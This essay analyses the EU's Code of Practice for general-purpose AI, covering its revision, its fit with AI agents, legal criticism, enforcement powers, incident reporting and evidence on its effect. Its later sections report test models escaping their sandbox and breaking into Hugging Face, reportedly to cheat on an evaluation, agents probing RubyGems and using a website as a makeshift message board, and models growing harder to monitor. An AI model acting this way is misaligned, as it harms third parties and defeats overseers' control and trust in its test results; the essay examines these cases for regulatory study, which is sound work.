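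A revised Code would not bind existing signatories automatically. The European Commission (2025) says it will invite them to sign any updated text and they may withdraw at any time. Each revision could therefore reopen the bargaining over signatures. When the Code came out, some of its supporters wanted a procedure for emergency updates that would take effect immediately in rare cases. The Commission has said only that it may propose a streamlined process. An emergency update probably could not bind signatories unless they had agreed to the procedure in advance.

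In the meantime, officials can adapt the Code by interpreting it. In October 2026, for example, DG CNECT published a report on the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who is responsible for risk inside a company. The commitment also requires companies to give those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, but "appropriate" is vague. The report analyses the commitment by the usual methods of EU law, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. It also uses the principle of *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives a rule practical effect.

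On that principle, one could argue that a monitoring team without enough computing power to run its tests lacks appropriate resources, because the commitment would achieve little if such a team satisfied it. An official can check a company against that reading without anyone having to negotiate a new text first.

The AI Office also explains its views at meetings of the Signatory Taskforce. In July 2026 it discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which may let a company proceed with more capable models if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). A broadly worded clause could undo much of a company's framework when competition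 is most intense.

Interpretation has limits. The report on Commitment 8 makes recommendations, so a company that ignores them does not in itself breach the Code. Interpretation also cannot remove an explicit exemption, such as the one for energy data. Civil society groups have even less influence in the Taskforce than they had over the drafting, because the Taskforce is a forum for signatories.

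### How well the Code fits AI agents

AI agents pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email. They came into wide use only after the legislature had settled the AI Act, so they are a good test of whether general wording can cover something new. Gardhouse and colleagues examined how the Act and the Code apply to them. One of the colleagues, Oueslati, had earlier argued that US companies were weakening the Code, so he had no obvious reason to judge it favourably.

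Researchers found the Code comparatively comprehensive and adaptive in how it identifies risks from unreliable agents. It requires companies to test a model as part of a larger system with tools attached, and to consider whether the model might keep learning after release or collude with other AI systems. For example, a company might have an agent manage customer requests for a long period and watch whether it starts to take actions nobody intended.

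The Code is weaker on what to do about a risk once a company has found it. Many conventional safeguards work best against a single harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. They are less effective when an agent gradually adopts a bad strategy, or when someone splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. External evaluations take place at intervals and can miss misuse that develops slowly. The Code briefly mentions making a model's reasoning transparent, but it does not prescribe emergency stops or any other specific way of controlling an agent.

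Uuk writes that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If developers can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning, one of the Code's few measures for overseeing agents will lose much of its value within two years of publication.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but fits them poorly. Their analysis suggests that the Code fits better, at least for finding risks. This supports the defenders' claim that general duties do not become outdated quickly, since the Code covers agents without amendment. But this generality also means that the Code gives companies little direction. It lists possible safeguards for agents without requiring any of them, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect this flexibility to lead to divergent interpretations and make enforcement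 harder.

### Overreach, prescription and haste

Some lawyers think that codes adapt the law too freely. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the third draft added duties that are not in the AI Act. His main example was external evaluation, since Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not require outsiders to do it. He also objected to the copyright measures, including one that would have companies try to find out whether a dataset's compilers had followed websites' instructions to crawlers. He argued that the legislature should be the one to create such duties, but did not claim that they were unreasonable.

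The European Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and creates no new obligations. That is legally correct, but less reassuring to a company that refuses to sign and then has to explain how its own measures compare. A better reply is that the Act requires the state of the art, which may include independent testing. The disagreement is hard to resolve because defenders value the Code for its adaptability. A code cannot adapt much without going beyond the explicit words of the statute, and doing so changes the law in practice without a vote. Even *The AI Act's GPAI Code* concedes that treating the Code as a living framework does not settle whether external assessment falls within the Act.

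Ebers also complained about the procedure. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards, whereas only a single vague article of the AI Act governed how the Code was drafted. He exaggerated in writing that the European Parliament had no input, since the chairs consulted its members in every round. He was closer to the truth about the member states, which played only a minor part because the AI Board had barely started work.

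He also assumed that the Commission would have to approve the Code by an implementing act, which cannot lawfully add to a statute. The Omnibus has removed that approval route, so his formal argument no longer applies. But codes have also lost a procedural safeguard, because an implementing act requires a vote by member-state experts.

Companies complained that the drafts were too prescriptive, and some said the same of the final text. Chatham House reports that Joel Kaplan of Meta said the Code's "over-reach" would throttle AI development in Europe, and that the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act and the Code. The final Code requires a great deal of process and paperwork, but it is hard to call it prescriptive about methods, given how much it leaves to the companies.

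The chairs had also made a concession on this point. Their second draft attached key performance indicators to the measures. They dropped all of them from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told participants not to expect the indicators in the final version. Redrafting can therefore weaken a code as well as strengthen it. The Commission's stated grounds for an update include experience with applying the rules, which could mean evidence of harm or complaints about cost. In principle, a revision cannot allow less than the Act requires, though the energy exemption already does.

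Peukert considers the process a success overall. Short deadlines and online meetings called at short notice made it possible to finish the Code, but he warns that such accelerated rule-making can produce unclear or insufficient rules. This complicates the pacing argument, because a code drafted in a hurry to keep up with the technology may need correcting sooner.

He also thinks that the process blurred accountability. No single party controlled the drafting, signing and approval, and nobody held a formal vote, so someone who objects to a particular rule cannot easily tell who is responsible for it. Because the signing and approval followed within three weeks, he infers that the final text already reflected the red lines of everyone who mattered. As he was one of the drafters, his account lends weight to the critics' claim that companies could influence the text because they could refuse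 to sign it. The AI Office has since used essentially the same method for a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content.

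## Whether the Code changes what developers do

Critics and defenders agree that the Code lets developers choose most of their own tests and risk limits. They disagree about whether a public authority can check what developers report and penalise those who fall short. If it can, officials can enforce even a vague commitment and tighten it over time; otherwise, companies are close to regulating themselves.

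*From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief by Prović and Lisa Soder for the think tank interface, concluded that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. Prović works at the AI Office, but she and Soder were frank about its difficulties. The Office would need staff who could scrutinise much richer companies, and the Commission would have to withstand pressure from the US government.

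### Who signed, and for what

Twenty-six companies signed the Code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

The length of that list is weak evidence about safety, because most of the 26 are smaller firms whose models carry no systemic risk. According to Prović, the Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to five to 15 providers at any time. She contrasts this with the roughly 33 models that exceeded the Act's computing threshold in mid-2025, although one provider can have several such models.

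Selective signing leaves gaps in the minimum standard that defenders hope the Code will set for all serious developers. A photographer who thinks a signatory has ignored an opt-out can use the complaints contact that the copyright chapter requires and cite specific commitments on web crawling. Against xAI or Meta, which have not signed that chapter, the photographer can rely only on the Act's short duty to have a copyright policy and whatever the company has chosen to put in that policy, so a breach is much harder to demonstrate.

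The Code's minimum standard is more widely accepted on safety than on copyright, since xAI accepted the safety chapter and Meta was the only large US developer to reject it. This is consistent with the drafting process, in which companies resisted the copyright rules more than the safety rules.

### Powers, staff and the first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers, in force since 2 August 2026, form a rough ladder:

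- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it (Article 92).
- It can order a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93).
- It can fine a provider (Article 101).

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Refusing an information request is enough on its own to lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This matters because the AI Office depends on companies for most of what it knows about their models.

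The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each of the 33 models in Prović's 2025 count, and companies have released many more since. The Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and it has recruited a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Even so, it could examine only a few models closely at once.

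The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says that supervision had been very cooperative until then, but that the Office now expected providers to have worked out whether their models carry systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. If Mätzler's reading is right, the Office is already using the Code to assess companies that refused to sign it.

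Commissioner Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office evidently takes external evaluation seriously, even though Martin Ebers thought the drafters had added that duty to the Act without authority.

The Office has also set up a public complaint tool, a reporting channel for firms that build on the models, and a whistleblower tool to collect information that companies do not volunteer. The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable, since outsiders rarely see how a company handles a failed test. But the final Code dropped the whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts and only refers to the existing EU directive, which Prović thinks would probably not protect employees in the United States, where several of the main developers are based.

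OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It did so even though both companies had signed the whole Code.

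By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic or fined either company. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Four months without a penalty is not long for EU enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission's first case against a platform was against X, and it took two years to reach a fine.

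### The Hugging Face incident as a test of reporting

Incident reporting is a good test of the Code because an official can compare a date with a deadline without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The first serious case arose in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), no employee had directed the models to do this, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days.

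In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already seen models reaching the internet from the test environment, according to the company's technical report, summarised in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A monitoring tool raised another alert in late June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

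The Code's deadlines for a first report run from the moment a signatory learns that its model was involved in a serious incident:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the five-day category best.

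Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But a Euractiv investigation and a legal analysis in Lawfare both confirm that OpenAI did report the incident to the Office. It is unclear whether the report came before the blog post, but even a later report could have met a five-day deadline, so the complaint does not establish a breach of the Code.

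Two other incidents are more awkward for OpenAI. In September 2026 independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official incident report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

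Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. The Act's definition allows this. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and several kinds of serious harm, but not a cybersecurity breach as such, and it does not mention failed break-in attempts. The Code's deadlines help only once a company has decided that an incident is serious. A company can therefore meet every deadline while the AI Office learns from outsiders about near misses, the events a cautious regulator would most want to hear about.

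Public pressure had some effect. The Commission warned developers in early September to take reporting seriously, and later that month OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. It is hard to know how much the Code contributed, since journalists, researchers and OpenAI's own employees were also pressing the company at the time.

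The Act may not have applied at all. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside the reporting rules. Lawyers raised the same doubt about the Commission's wider inquiries, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) and Hannes Bastians argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

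The Code covers more of a model's development than the Act's exemption suggests. Signatories commit to assessing risk at milestones throughout development, before any release. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act or obstructing its enforcement. If the Act does not cover testing before release, nobody can enforce the commitments OpenAI and Anthropic made about it. The critics would then have found a serious weakness, but it would come from the exemption the legislature wrote, not from lobbying over the Code.

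### Did signing change the companies' safety practices?

In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account can show that a company complies, but not that the Code caused it to. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. The drafters built on these documents, so the companies already followed much of what became the Code.

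In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues searched companies' published documents for passages that matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the Code largely restates what leading developers had already said they would do, although published commitments don't prove that developers follow them.

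The Code still has some value because a signatory that weakens its framework has to justify the change to the AI Office, whereas a company can abandon a voluntary framework whenever a competitor pulls ahead. Any backsliding this prevents would be difficult to observe.

The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, allows a rough comparison of companies before and after they signed the Code. A panel of outside experts graded companies' safety practices in July 2025 and again in December.

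| Company | Position on the Code | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (Google) | C− | C |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | D | D |
| Meta | Refused | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not on the first list | F | D |

Two of the three full signatories improved their grades slightly, but DeepSeek, which did not sign, improved more. The grades show no sign of a large early effect, though they cover much besides the Code, and five months without any threat of fines is a short time to judge it. Later comparisons will be harder to interpret because California's law now requires safety frameworks from signatories and non-signatories alike.

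More specific changes are better evidence. In July 2025, the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for it to its own framework that September. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks tracked by its framework in April, but by signing the Code it agreed to assess harmful manipulation. Google may have planned its change before the Code was final, but the Code required more of signatories on this risk than at least one leading company had chosen to do on its own.

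### Whether the tests measure the right risks

A company can also run every test it promised and learn little about the dangers listed in the Code. Matteo Prandi and colleagues examined this possibility in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), using 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They had a language model judge which of the Code's listed capabilities and tendencies, if any, each question tested.

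Coverage was very uneven. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, though these abilities are central to loss of control, one of the Code's four mandatory risks.

Some tests for these risks already existed. The UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication, in April 2025, and several groups were testing whether models would deceive their overseers. The Code asks for state-of-the-art evaluation, so a signatory that relied on popular benchmarks alone would not meet that standard. The study is best read as warning officials that a long table of benchmark scores can contain no information about the risks they are responsible for.

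Evaluators have since built much better tests of autonomous work, including METR's tests of skills relevant to AI research. But in one of the summer's incidents, according to Stan, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. A score obtained that way would be worthless, and an AI Office that saw only the score could not tell. To rely on a company's results, officials now also need records of how the model behaved during the test. They can demand both under Articles 91 and 92, if they know what to ask for and have enough staff to read the answers.

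### The longer record of the disinformation code

The EU has eight years of experience with this approach on online disinformation. Under the first code, from 2018, platforms reported on their own conduct. In its 2020 assessment, the Commission complained that the reporting was inconsistent and that there was too little data to verify it. The European Court of Auditors found in *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021) that the code had not achieved its aim of holding platforms accountable.

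The stronger code of 2022 contained 44 commitments and 128 measures, with much more detailed reporting. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok carried out the code in the first half of 2024. Despite the more detailed reporting, its report, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), found wide gaps between the companies' commitments and what they could show they had done.

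Signatories of the disinformation code could choose their commitments, much as xAI chose one chapter of the AI code, and they chose fewer as the code gained legal force. On 1 July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Since then the Commission has used it as a benchmark for whether large platforms manage the risk of disinformation, and independent auditors have had to check each year whether signatories keep their commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, calculated in *Big Tech is Backing Out of Commitments Countering Disinformation* (2025) that the large platforms withdrew before the change from nearly a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022, with fact-checking the most affected.

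The AI Code has had a law and fines behind it from the start, so the failure of the 2018 code is a poor guide to its prospects. The retreat before July 2025 is more relevant because it suggests that signatories may reconsider when commitments become burdensome. For the AI Code, that could happen after a first fine or at the next revision. The AI Code also has no equivalent of the yearly outside audit. External evaluators test a signatory's models but do not check its compliance with the Code as a whole.

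X went further than the other platforms and left the disinformation code in May 2023, three months before the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms. X was still subject to the Act after leaving. The Commission opened formal proceedings against it that December, partly over how it dealt with manipulated information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. It had not yet decided whether X was doing enough against disinformation, the question on which the code would have been most useful.
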